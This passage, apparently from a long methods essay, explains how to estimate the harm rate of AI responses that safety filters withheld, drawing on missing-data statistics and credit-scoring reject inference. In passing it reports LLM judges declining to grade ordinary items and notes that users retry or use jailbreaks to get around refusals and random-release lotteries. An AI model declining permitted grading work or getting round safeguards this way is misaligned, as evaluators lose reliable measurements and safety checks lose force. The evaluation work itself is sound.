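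An evaluator can restore ignorability in a technical sense without learning anything about the withheld responses. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested an output filter on prompts with intermediate risk scores. The filter released a response only if it estimated the probability of harm to be below 0.5. They also set the model to choose the most likely word every time, so each prompt always produced the same response. If the filter also made the same decision every time it saw the same response, the prompt determined both the response and whether it was released, so refusal and harm were independent given the prompt. But each prompt was then either always served or always blocked, so positivity failed.

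Logging the filter's score for every response makes the missing outcomes ignorable, because responses with equal scores get equal treatment. But no response with a score of 0.5 or more reaches a user, so someone has to keep the withheld text and grade it to learn how harmful those responses are.

### Why the logs cannot settle the question

An analyst can test whether outcomes are missing completely at random, for example by checking whether served and refused requests have similar records. There is generally no such test for missing at random. *Diagnosing missing always at random in multivariate data* (2017) explains that the definition of missing at random involves the missing values, so observed data alone cannot disprove the assumption. Ehrhardt and colleagues reach the same conclusion for lending, where nobody sees whether unfinanced applicants would have repaid.

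Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove the stronger result that any model in which missingness depends on the unseen values has a counterpart in which it does not, and that the two fit the observed data equally well. They construct the counterpart by splitting the fitted model into two parts. The first describes the observed values and which values are missing, and the second describes the missing values given everything else. The observed data constrain only the first part, so they can replace the second with the version that missing at random implies, which changes the predictions for the unseen values but not the fit.

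The output-filter example shows how far apart two such models can be. An analyst who sees only the served responses and the number withheld could explain the log in either of these ways:

| Per 1,000 responses | Selective filter | Indiscriminate filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses written | 300 | 43 |
| Share of harmful responses blocked | 90% | 30.5% |
| Share of harmless responses blocked | 5% | 30.5% |
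| Harmless responses shown | 665 | 665 |
| Harmful responses shown | 30 | 30 |
| Responses withheld | 305 | 305 |
| Harmful responses among those withheld | 270 | 13 |

The log contains only the numbers shown and withheld, which are the same in both columns. A million more responses would make those numbers more precise but would not favour either explanation. Statisticians have devised tests of missing at random against particular alternatives, but Molenberghs and colleagues stress that the results depend on the alternative model being correct, which the observed data cannot establish.

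Justifying ignorability therefore requires knowing how the system refuses requests. An AI operator may be better placed to know this than a lender. A bank may be unable to reconstruct why an employee turned someone down years ago, whereas an operator can check what information its filter uses, whether the filter runs before or after the model, and when each version went live. An outside evaluator often has to rely on the operator's account.

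### Graders that decline to grade

So far we have assumed that every served response gets a verdict, but when the grader is a model, it may refuse to give one. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 models as judges on four tasks. In one task, the judge had to choose which of two passages from a medical collection better answered a query. Claude Sonnet declined 24.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 5.1%, while the other 23 judges never declined.

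Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that such verdicts are not missing at random, and that those on sensitive topics are the most likely to be missing. Their results show that refusals depend on the judge and the task, since Sonnet declined nothing on the other three tasks. But they did not determine what Sonnet's missing verdicts would have been, so their conclusion remains a plausible inference.

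Missing verdicts are also easy to overlook. On the same task, the researchers' program could not read 22.4% of Sonnet's replies because of their format. If a program counted refusals and unreadable replies together, they would all look like formatting errors. Providers also mark refusals with different codes, such as "refusal", "content_filter" and "SAFETY". A script that recognises only one of these will count no refusals from other companies' judges.

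The wording of the grading instructions can affect whether a judge answers. An evaluator who compares two sets of instructions only on the items that got a verdict under both may therefore be using an unusual subset. Bellibatlu and colleagues address this by repeating their comparisons on the items that every judge answered and by reporting a worst case that counts every refusal as a disagreement.

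In a safety evaluation, the responses that a grader declines to grade may well be the harmful ones. In the invented log of 100,000 requests, the high-risk band had 200 served responses, 20 of them harmful. If the grader had declined half of the harmful responses and none of the harmless ones, the evaluator would have had 190 verdicts, 10 of them "harmful". The measured rate among served responses would have been 5.3% instead of 10%, an error separate from any caused by leaving out the 1,800 refused requests.

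One remedy is to send declined items to a second grader. Kireyev used one model to label whether responses were refusals, and used WildGuard when a content filter rejected the request to the first model. Together the two models labelled about 99% of conversations, and they agreed on 89% of the responses that both labelled. That agreement rate does not cover the responses that only WildGuard labelled, which are the ones the content filter had rejected, but a person can check a sample of those in the log.

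## Reweighting the served requests

Reweighting, which statisticians call inverse-probability weighting, gives a served request more weight the less likely the system was to serve requests of its kind. Horvitz and Thompson proposed the idea in 1952 for sample surveys in which some households are less likely to be selected than others. A household with a one-in-ten chance of selection stands for ten households like it, including itself. If ignorability and positivity hold, the method can recover the harm rate for all requests from the served ones alone.

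### The calculation

The analyst first estimates each request's chance of service from its record. Statisticians call this chance the propensity score:

e(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x)

Each served request then gets a weight of 1/e(x), and the analyst takes the weighted average of the graders' verdicts:

estimated harm rate = Σ [Aᵢ Yᵢ / ê(Xᵢ)] ÷ Σ [Aᵢ / ê(Xᵢ)]

The hat on ê marks an estimate. Both sums run over all requests, but refused ones drop out because their *A* is 0. Kang and Schafer (2008) note in *Demystifying Double Robustness* that dividing by the sum of the weights, as here, is often more precise than dividing by the number of requests.

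In the invented log of 100,000 requests, the chance of service in each risk band is the number served divided by the number received.

| Risk band | Requests | Served | Chance of service | Weight | Harmful among served | Estimated harmful among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90,000 | 89,000 | 98.9% | 1.01 | 89 | 90 |
| Middle | 8,000 | 6,000 | 75% | 1.33 | 120 | 160 |
| High | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 10 | 20 | 200 |
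| All | 100,000 | 95,200 | 95.2% | | 229 | 450 |

The estimated harm rate rises from 0.24% to 0.45%. Of the 450 harmful responses, 221 belong to refused requests, which puts the rate among those requests at 4.6%.

The 20 harmful responses in the high band now account for 200 of the 450. Reversing one grader verdict in that band would change the total by 10, compared with about 1 in the low band. A rough 95% interval for the reweighted rate is 0.36% to 0.54%. The high band contains 0.2% of the served requests but contributes about 86% of the variance. The unweighted rate has a narrower interval, 0.21% to 0.27%, but it describes served requests only.

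With three bands, an analyst could get the same answer by multiplying each band's harm rate by its number of requests. Weighting becomes more useful when the record has many features and few requests share all of them. The analyst then fits a model, often a logistic regression, that uses the features to predict whether a request is served, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of that model. Survey designers know their selection probabilities exactly because they choose them, but the analyst of a log usually has to estimate them. Kang and Schafer warn that small errors matter most where the chance is close to zero. If a request has a 1% chance of being served and the model estimates 2%, its weight falls from 100 to 50.

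The weights can correct only for differences that the record contains. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, tested this on language models in a setting where the true rate was known. They gave models arithmetic problems, changed an intermediate value in each, and checked whether the model reached the correct new answer. Some published evaluations of this kind score only the problems that the model originally got right, so a correct original answer corresponds to a served request. GLM-5.3 passed the check on 50.7% of all 1,000 problems and on 58.1% of those it had originally got right, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. Weighting the second group by the number of operations in each problem removed only 23% to 34% of the gap, depending on how Pan and Pan modelled the weights. Even among problems with the same number of operations,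 those the model got right differed from those it got wrong. A safety log usually holds more than one number about each request, so weighting might remove more of the gap there, but the analyst could not check this without the true rate.

### Doubly robust estimation

An analyst can also use the served requests to fit a second model, m̂(x), which predicts the probability that the response to a request with record *x* is harmful. A doubly robust estimator combines the two models:

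estimated harm rate = (1/n) Σ { m̂(Xᵢ) + [Aᵢ / ê(Xᵢ)] · [Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)] }

The first term is the predicted probability of harm, which the analyst computes for every request, served or refused. The second term is a correction that applies only to served requests. It equals the verdict minus the prediction, multiplied by the request's weight. If the model predicts too little harm among served requests of some kind, the correction adds the shortfall back for all requests of that kind.

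The high band shows how this works. Under ignorability, the right total there is about 200 harmful responses.

| Predicted harm rate | Assumed chance of service | Sum of predictions | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (right) | 10% (right) | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 5% (wrong) | 10% (right) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 10% (right) | 20% (wrong) | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 5% (wrong) | 20% (wrong) | 100 | 50 | 150 |

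"Doubly robust" means that the estimate approaches the truth in large samples if either model is right. Choe and colleagues show that when both are somewhat wrong, the bias is at most the product of the two models' errors, divided by the smallest chance any request had of being served. The bias is therefore small when both errors are small, unless some requests had almost no chance of being served.

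Moderate errors in both models can make a doubly robust estimate much less accurate. Kang and Schafer simulated a population with a true average of 210, in which the half with recorded outcomes averaged 200 and the other half 220. They gave the analyst distorted versions of the variables that determined the outcome and whether it was recorded. Both of the resulting models passed the usual checks, and their predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models. Yet Kang and Schafer conclude that, in at least some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one", because none of the doubly robust methods that they tried did better than predicting the missing values by regression alone.

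Double robustness gives no protection when ignorability fails. In the earlier example of an output filter, 30% of a model's responses to one prompt were harmful, but only 4.3% of the responses that users saw were harmful. Even if an analyst knew the exact chance of service (69.5%) and the exact harm rate among served responses, the doubly robust estimate would still be 4.3%.

Choe and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with a known answer. Two classifiers labelled 2,000 points, and each abstained 80% of the time near its decision boundary and 20% of the time elsewhere. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times and counted how often each method's 95% confidence interval missed the true difference between the classifiers' counterfactual scores. A sound method should miss about 5% of the time.

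| How the models were fitted | Prediction alone ("plug-in") | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Random forest | 64% | 14% | 5% |
| Super learner (a blend of several methods) | 91% | 3% | 5% |

Prediction alone did badly because its intervals were very narrow and centred on the wrong value. With the super learner, weighting alone was reliable, but its intervals were twice as wide as the doubly robust ones. Double robustness did not help in the first row, where straight-line models could capture neither the pattern of abstention nor the pattern of scores. The doubly robust interval missed the true value every time and did worse than weighting alone, whose intervals were about twice as wide.

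Choe and colleagues designed this simulation so that ignorability held and a classifier had at least a 20% chance of answering any given point. When they lowered that minimum below 20% in a further experiment, the doubly robust intervals began to miss the true value too often. The threshold depends on the problem, but many safety filters probably serve far fewer than 20% of the requests they score as most dangerous.

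### Requests that the system never serves

If the system had refused all 2,000 high-band requests, their chance of being served would be zero and their weight, 1/0, would be undefined. The other two bands would still give an estimate of 250 harmful responses, but the high band could add anywhere from 0 to 2,000. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.25% to 2.25%, and more data on the other bands would not narrow that range.

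Software may not warn of this, because the weighted sums include only served requests and the program never computes the undefined weight. Dividing by all 100,000 requests gives 0.25%, which assumes that no high-band response would have been harmful. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 98,000, gives 0.26%, which assumes that the high band is as safe as the average of the others. A logistic regression on a continuous risk score also hides the gap, because its fitted chances of being served are never exactly zero.

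Reweighting also works poorly when the chance of service is very small. If the system had served 2 of the 2,000 requests, each served request would have a weight of 1,000. With a true harm rate of 10%, there is an 81% chance that both responses are harmless, which makes the overall estimate 0.25%. There is an 18% chance that one is harmful, which makes it 1.25%, and a 1% chance that both are, which makes it 2.25%. These estimates average to the correct 0.45%, but a single log would give one of the three incorrect values.

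The model's own refusals depend more on chance than a fixed filter's do, although how much depends on the settings. When Larsen sent harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, the judge's label changed between random seeds for 23.6% of them at a temperature of 1.0 and 5.1% at a temperature of zero. Prompts with alarming words such as "bomb" tended to be treated more consistently, so positivity is probably weakest for the most blatant requests.

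Banasik and Crook point out that, paradoxically, the lending version of the method makes weighting impossible when the lender follows its scorecard exactly and the analyst knows the scorecard. Every accepted applicant then had a 100% chance of acceptance and every rejected applicant had none, so each accepted case represents only itself and no case represents the rejected applicants.

Their own data show how an imperfect model can make weighting look possible. In one experiment, they ranked 6,446 loan applicants by a score and treated the top 1,289 as accepted. They then modelled acceptance using coarser versions of the variables behind the score. The model wrongly predicted rejection for 167 of the accepted applicants, and the weights made these 167 stand for 5,157 people. Where the predicted chance of acceptance was lowest, 37 accepted applicants stood for 4,641 people, or about 125 each.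 These 37 had ranked in the top fifth because of details the coarser model missed, not by chance, so they were doubtful stand-ins for applicants with much lower scores.

Using more features from the record therefore usually makes ignorability more plausible, because fewer relevant differences are left out, but it also makes decisions more predictable, which threatens positivity. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) explain this trade-off in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. They prove that if every case keeps at least some fixed chance of each decision, the two groups' average features must become nearly equal as the number of features grows, unless the features are strongly correlated. Served and refused requests are unlikely to be that similar in a log that describes each request with a thousand numbers.

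Their analysis also suggests a way to check positivity. If every request has at least a 5% chance of being served, no group that an analyst can define from the record should have a long-run refusal rate above 95%. An analyst can train a classifier to look for groups that exceed this limit. The check is simpler if the operator confirms that refusals depend on the request only through a single risk score, because positivity then needs to hold only across values of that score.

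### Trimming and clipping

Analysts often respond to very large weights by trimming, which means dropping the kinds of case that had little chance of being served. If an analyst drops the high band from the invented log, the estimate becomes 250 harmful responses in 98,000 requests, or 0.26%. This can be correct for the low and middle bands, which make up 98% of the traffic, but it leaves out 200 of the estimated 450 harmful responses. Choe and colleagues point out that conclusions drawn after trimming apply only to the cases that remain.

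Clipping keeps every served case but caps the weights. Suppose a system serves 0.5% of some kind of request, and the analyst treats any serving probability below 2% as 2%. The weight on each of those served requests falls from 200 to 50, so the estimate includes only a quarter of the harm from that kind of request. Clipping makes estimates more stable, but it biases the estimated harm rate downwards when the rarely served requests are also the most harmful.

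An estimate can also be right by luck when positivity fails. Choe and colleagues compared two image classifiers on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard test set. The classifiers made identical predictions, but one abstained when its confidence fell below 0.8 and the other below 0.5. The true difference in counterfactual score was therefore zero. Each classifier followed a fixed rule, so it either always or never answered a given photograph, which violates positivity. The doubly robust interval, from −0.005 to 0.018, still included zero.

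Choe and colleagues attribute this to coincidence. The two classifiers abstained on similar photographs, and their hidden predictions on those photographs scored about the same (0.604 and 0.576). The errors in the two estimates probably cancelled when the researchers subtracted one estimate from the other. An evaluator estimating the harm rate of a single system can't rely on this cancellation.

### A guaranteed minimum chance of an answer

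Choe and colleagues propose to solve the positivity problem by regulation. A company under audit would have to give evaluators a version of its system that reveals the hidden prediction in at least a fixed share of the cases where it would normally abstain. The company and the evaluator would agree on the share, and the company would not have to hand over the whole classifier. Without such a rule, a company could defeat the audit by making its system almost always abstain on the inputs it handles badly.

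For a safety filter, the lottery could restore ignorability as well as positivity. Suppose the output filter flags 305 of 1,000 responses, 270 of them harmful, and the system releases a random tenth of the flagged responses and records which ones the lottery released. An evaluator would see about 30 flagged responses, about 27 of them harmful. Giving each a weight of 10 yields an estimate of about 270 harmful flagged responses. Adding the 30 harmful responses that the filter missed gives about 300, which is the true total. This works because the lottery, unlike the filter, selects responses regardless of their content.

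The objection is that a live system would knowingly answer some of the requests that its operator considers most dangerous. Choe and colleagues accept that their requirement conflicts with how companies deploy such systems. Users can easily exploit even a small chance of an answer by repeating a request. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one answer, and after 300 tries the chance is 95%. Some users already behave this way, as the empty messages in Kireyev's data show. An ordinary safety test might not reveal the danger. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates were near zero with only a few samples per prompt and levelled off only after a moderate number. An operator could give repeated requests the same lottery result, but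 users could get a new draw by rewording them.

A very low minimum would also make the estimate imprecise. If the system answered 1% of an otherwise blocked high band, the evaluator would see 20 responses, about two of them harmful. There would be a 12% chance of seeing no harmful responses, which would make the estimate for the band zero. Precision depends mainly on the number of harmful responses observed. With 25, the standard error is about a fifth of the estimate, and halving it takes about 100. In a live system, those harmful responses would go to real users.

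The proposal by Choe and colleagues avoids most of this risk if only evaluators can use the special version, because no user would then receive the hidden responses. But an evaluator with that much cooperation from the company could instead ask it to run the model on every refused request.

### A natural experiment in public chat logs

A model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. Kireyev's RAW ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild") study of November 2026 uses this variation to test whether refusals drive users away. One prompt, for a story about characters from the film *Encanto*, appears word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4-Turbo, which refused it nine times and answered it once. Since the prompt was the same, which conversation got the answer was largely random.

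Few prompts recur exactly, so Kireyev also relied on statistical adjustment. The 354,127 conversations form 19 groups rather than 15 because some of the 15 models appear in more than one set of conversations. Kireyev kept only prompts with some sign of risk, described each by 1,024 numbers for the text and one moderation score, and trained models to predict refusal and whether the user would send another message.

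A doubly robust formula then combined the predictions. Its weights made the answered conversations resemble the refused ones, so the result describes the prompts that the model did refuse. Each answered conversation gets a weight of

P(refused | X) / P(answered | X)

For one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, the model predicted a 29% chance that the user would have continued after an answer. The user left, which counts as evidence that the refusal made them less likely to continue. In the answered conversation, the predicted chance was 37%, but that user left too, which moves the estimate back towards zero. Averaged over all 36,410 conversations in the group, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 13.4 percentage points.

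The same example shows how rough the weights can be. The fitted chance of refusal for the answered conversation was 49.7%, which gives a weight of about 1. The ten conversations alone, with nine refusals and one answer, would suggest a weight of 9, so that answer would count about nine times as much. Ten conversations are too few to show that the fitted value is wrong, and the model was also fitted to similar prompts.

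Thirteen of the 19 groups had enough data for a precise estimate. In the table, "risky" traffic is a sample that Kireyev drew entirely from prompts with some sign of risk. "General" traffic is an ordinary sample, but the analysis used only the prompts in it that showed some sign of risk.

| Model | Source of conversations | Effect of a refusal on continuing (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
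| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
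| Koala-13b | LMSYS-Chat-1M | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no chat training) | LMSYS-Chat-1M | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven groups, refusals clearly made users less likely to continue. The other six intervals include zero. GPT-4o has two quite different estimates, so the effect depends on the users as well as the model. Kireyev traces the positive figure for GPT-3.5-turbo to users who kept retrying. Pairing each refused prompt with a similar answered one gave an estimate of +7.0 points, which fell to +1.9 when the pairs had to come from different users.

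Kireyev checked the results with three other estimators. A trimmed version, which dropped prompts with a refusal chance below 10% or above 90%, typically differed from the main estimate by 1 point. Matching on the moderation score alone differed by 4.4 points, which is unsurprising because it paired prompts as different as a request for code to "destroy world" and an exam question about a facial nerve. All four methods assume ignorability, so their agreement is not evidence for it. In six of the 13 groups, a hidden factor would have to at least triple the odds of refusal between matched prompts to overturn the result. Effects in the other groups could be more fragile.

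### What the design would need to measure harm

RAW measures whether a user sends another message, not harm. Another message is an ambiguous sign even of satisfaction. Of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal in the 13 groups, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and about 20% tried a jailbreak or some other form of pressure.

The formula would carry over to harm quite easily. Let the outcome be whether the user sees a harmful response. After a refusal this is always 0, so the effect of refusing on the refused prompts is

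0 − P(Y = 1 if answered | refused)

which is the missing harm rate with a minus sign. An analyst would need to grade only the answered conversations and apply Kireyev's weights to the verdicts. The released data contain no conversation text, but researchers can obtain it from the two original collections.

Prompts would have to match more closely, though, because similar requests can get answers that differ in harm. Close matches are scarce. For Vicuna-13b, Kireyev found 61 matched pairs among 537 refusals, and some were only loosely similar. If 5% of the answers were harmful, 61 pairs would contain about three harmful ones. Repeat users reduce the information further, since 77% to 84% of matched pairs in the three largest WildChat groups came from the same internet address.

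Errors in the refusal labels would also change which responses the graders read. Kireyev's main labels counted some of GPT-4o-mini's responses in general traffic as refusals, but a second judge classified 82% of those as answers. Many of these may be partial answers, such as "I can't do that, but here is something similar." If the analyst counts them as refusals, the verdicts will leave out any harm they contain. The analyst would also have to confirm that no output filter had removed harmful answers before they reached the log.

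Even with perfect labels and close matches, the design provides little information about prompts that a model almost always refuses. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the fitted chance of refusal was above 90%. Kireyev left the model out of the main results because its interval was 23 points wide. The full estimate was −24.5 points. The trimmed estimate, which leaves out the prompts that the model refused most consistently, was −18.0 points.

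## Assigning outcomes to refused requests by augmentation and parceling

In augmentation, the analyst predicts an outcome for each refused request and adds the prediction to the data. This produces an estimate even when reweighting fails because the system refused every request of some kind. Lenders have developed several versions of augmentation, and most begin with a model of the accepted cases.

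### Extrapolating from served requests

The analyst uses only the served requests to fit a model that predicts the probability of a harmful response from a request's record, then applies the model to the refused requests. In the invented log of 100,000 requests, the simplest such model uses the harmful rates among served requests in the three bands, which are 0.1%, 2% and 10%. It predicts 1, 40 and 180 harmful responses among the refused requests, or 221 in all. Adding the 229 that graders observed gives a total of 450 and an overall rate of 0.45%. Reweighting gave the same figure, and both methods depend on ignorability.

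If the system had refused the whole high band, the analyst would also have to guess how the harmful rate continues beyond the data. Feelders (2003), in *An Overview of Model Based Reject Inference for Credit Scoring*, points out that lenders with a strict cut-off face this problem even when outcomes are missing at random. The log would give only the rates for the low and middle bands. If the bands are equally spaced, a straight line through those two rates predicts 3.9% for the high band, or 78 harmful responses to its 2,000 requests. A logistic curve, the usual choice in credit scoring, also fits the served requests perfectly but predicts 29%, or almost 590.

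Credit modellers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Tom (2023), in *Reject Inference Fallacies*, argues that inferring rejects' outcomes from a model of approved applicants "provides no new information", but that such a model already extrapolates quite well. Gayler (2017), in *A case study of reject inference*, agrees that it adds no information but describes a dataset on which extrapolation was very misleading. That dataset included outcomes from outside the lender, which most lenders' own records lack.

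### Turning probabilities into outcomes

*Hard-cutoff augmentation* labels a refused request harmful if its predicted probability of harm is above a chosen cutoff, and harmless otherwise. The analyst then refits the model to all the requests. On the invented log, the result depends almost entirely on the cutoff.

| Cut-off | Refused requests labelled harmful | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.23% |
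| 5% | 1,800 | 2.03% |
| 1% | 3,800 | 4.03% |

A cut-off of 50% assigns each request its more likely outcome. Ehrhardt and colleagues note that defaults are rare, so this rule labels most rejected applicants "good", and sometimes all of them. Harmful responses are usually rarer than defaults, so a safety team using the rule could easily conclude that its refusals had prevented no harm.

Another option is to choose the cut-off at which the predicted number of bad cases among accepted ones equals the actual number. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, warn that this cut-off is likely to be wrong for the whole population. To label 229 served requests harmful, the analyst would have to include all 200 in the high band, although only 20 of those got harmful responses. The same cut-off would label all 1,800 refused high-band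 requests harmful.

*Fuzzy augmentation* avoids the cut-off by replacing each rejected applicant with two records, one bad and one good, weighted by the predicted probability of each outcome (Zeng and Zhao, 2014, *A Rule of Thumb for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*). The 1,800 refused high-band requests then count as 180 harmful and 1,620 harmless ones. Refitting gives a harmful rate of (20 + 180) / (200 + 1,800), or 10%, which is the rate the analyst started with.

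Zeng and Zhao prove that the same thing happens with any logistic regression, unless the analyst also changes which variables the model uses. Ehrhardt and colleagues reach the same result and show that it holds whatever caused the rejections. Fuzzy augmentation therefore doesn't improve the model, whether or not ignorability holds. Ehrhardt and colleagues also find that "Twins", an in-house method at the French lender Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, reproduces the original scorecard. Twins fits one model of repayment and another of who gets financed, then uses both scores as inputs to a third.

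Fuzzy augmentation gives an evaluator the overall harm rate of 0.45%, but the evaluator could calculate that from just the original model and a count of refused requests in each band. The refit can also make the figure look more precise than it is. With 200 graded responses, the standard error of the high band's 10% rate is about 2.1 percentage points, but software that treats the 1,800 inferred outcomes as real will report about 0.7. Crook and Banasik warn of understated standard errors when lenders use a cut-off, and the same problem arises here. Nguyen (2016), in *Reject inference in application scorecards*, counts a sharp fall in standard errors as evidence that reject inference represents the population better. That seems mistaken, since the extra records are calculated from the accepted ones.

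Nguyen also describes a random version, in which the analyst labels a reject bad if a random number between 0 and 1 is below its predicted probability of being bad. This needs no fractional weights, but the result changes from run to run. The high band would get about 180 harmful labels on average, and two runs could easily differ by 20.

### Relabelling in rounds

Some methods repeat the labelling. *Reject inference applied to logistic regression for credit scoring* (1993), by Joanes, adapts iterative reclassification. The analyst labels the rejects with a model fitted to the accepted applicants, refits the model to all applicants, and relabels the rejects with the new model. The analyst repeats the refitting and relabelling until the labels stop changing.

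Labels can be stable but wrong. If an analyst uses a 50% cut-off on the invented log, the first round labels all 1,800 refused high-band requests harmless. The band's estimated harmful rate falls from 10% to 1%, and further rounds change nothing. Henley (1995) objects in *Statistical aspects of credit scoring* that the procedure only reinforces the structure of the original model.

Ehrhardt and colleagues show that reclassification is biased even when ignorability holds and the model has the right form, and that more data does not remove the bias. To illustrate this, they simulated 10,000 applicants and rejected everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was below 30%. A model fitted to the accepted applicants alone was very close to one fitted to the whole population. Reclassification did worse than ignoring the rejects in this way, because it replaced every uncertain case with a definite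 label. This made the fitted curve too steep, with predicted probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

*Self-learning* is more cautious because it labels only the rejects with the most extreme predictions, where the model is most confident. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard procedure, in which the analyst labels these rejects, adds them to the accepted cases, refits the model, and repeats the process on the remaining rejects. This assumes that accepted and rejected cases come from the same distribution, but a working scorecard makes their distributions differ. Early mistakes then affect every later round.

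Rare outcomes make this worse if "most confident" means the top and bottom few per cent of predictions. Suppose an analyst labels as harmful the tenth of refused requests with the highest predictions. All 480 would come from the high band, and under ignorability only about 48 of them would have had harmful responses. After refitting, the estimated rate for that band would be 500 out of 680, or 74%, and the next round would start from that estimate.

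Kozodoi and colleagues later developed bias-aware self-learning, a version with several safeguards. Before labelling, it discards the rejects that least resemble the accepted applicants and those that resemble them most. It labels the rest with a simple model that is less prone to overconfidence, then trains a more powerful model on the result. It also adds more bad cases than good ones, because rejected applicants are probably riskier. The method is designed to improve a scorecard's predictions, and Kozodoi and colleagues say they do not aim to remove all the bias. It is a poor fit for measuring harm because the requests it discards as too unfamiliar may include the most dangerous ones.

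### Why the refused records cannot help by themselves

In *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), David Hand and William Henley conclude that the distribution of rejected applicants cannot help reject inference without extra assumptions. This surprises many people because a lender may have thousands of detailed applications from people it rejected.

The reason lies in how statisticians fit models, which is usually by choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. For a served request, the data include the outcome, so the probability depends on the harm rate. For a refused request, the analyst knows only the record and the refusal. Under ignorability, the probability of that refusal is

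P(A = 0 | x) · [P(Y = 1 | x) + P(Y = 0 | x)] = P(A = 0 | x)

The terms in the square brackets always add up to 1, so the refusal is equally probable whether the harm rate is 1% or 90%, and even a million refused records would not favour either rate. The analyst can learn from refused records how common each kind of request is, which is needed for an overall rate, but not how harmful the responses would have been. Dropping the ignorability assumption does not help because, as Feelders explains, the data then determine the chance of acceptance and the outcomes of accepted cases, but not the outcomes of rejected cases.

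Feelders also shows how an assumption about the distribution of scores can make the rejects useful. Suppose half of all applicants are good risks and half are bad. The good risks' scores follow a bell curve centred on 6 and the bad risks' scores one centred on 2, and the lender accepts everyone above 3. Only 14% of accepted applicants are bad risks, and they score about 3.5 on average, compared with 2 for all bad risks, so the accepted cases alone misrepresent the group. An analyst who knows that both groups follow bell curves can fit the two curves to all the scores, including those of rejected applicants, and recover the missing part of the bad risks' curve.

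The shape of the curves is hard to know. The scores of chatbot requests might well form two clusters, but they could correspond to two topics, such as chemistry and fiction, and have little to do with which responses would be harmful.

In *Lean Models and Reject Inference*, Banasik and Crook (2003) restate Hand and Henley's argument that if one model describes accepted and rejected applicants equally well, the accepted ones are enough to estimate it, and if not, the model is wrong and the lender should replace it. Banasik and Crook defend reject inference as a precaution for lenders who cannot tell which case applies, and describe it as useless at worst. But according to the analysis by Ehrhardt and colleagues, reclassification can add bias where there was none.

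### Parceling

*Parceling* adds an explicit assumption from outside the data. In the version Ehrhardt and colleagues describe, the analyst sorts applicants into bands by predicted risk and multiplies the predicted default rate of the rejects in each band by a "prudence factor" greater than 1. The analyst then adds the rejects to the data as in fuzzy augmentation. The factor is used because staff who rejected an applicant may have seen something worrying, such as a supporting document, that is missing from the data. Parceling is therefore meant for outcomes that are missing not at random.

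Suppose a safety team assumes that refused requests are three times as harmful as served ones in the same band.

| Risk band | Refused | Harmful rate among served | Assumed rate among refused | Harmful among refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 2% | 6% | 120 |
| High | 1,800 | 10% | 30% | 540 |
| All | 4,800 | 0.24% | 13.8% | 663 |

With the 229 observed harmful responses, the total is 892 and the overall rate is 0.89%, about twice the estimate under ignorability. For a multiplier *m* that is the same in every band, the total is

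229 + 221*m*

The 229 and the 221 come from the log, but *m* is the team's assumption. The log would be the same whether the true value of *m* was 1, 3 or 8, so the 0.89% follows from that assumption and is not evidence for it. Ehrhardt and colleagues state that prudence factors cannot be estimated from the data or tested. In their own experiments they use 1.15 in every band, which they call common in-house practice. That factor would give 0.48% on the invented log. Nguyen makes a similar complaint about analysts who set rejects' default rates from experience, because different rates lead to completely different results.

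"Three times as harmful" is also ambiguous, because it could compare all refused requests with all served ones or only those in the same band. Zeng and Zhao compare the bad rate of all rejected applicants with that of all accepted ones, and suggest raising the rejected rate if it is not high enough, for example twice the accepted rate. Three times the overall served rate of 0.24% is 0.72%, which would mean only 35 harmful responses among the 4,800 refused requests. Far more, 221, are expected under ignorability, because refused requests come mostly from riskier bands. A multiplier for parceling therefore has to be the ratio of the refused rate to the served rate within a band.

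### Where a multiplier could come from

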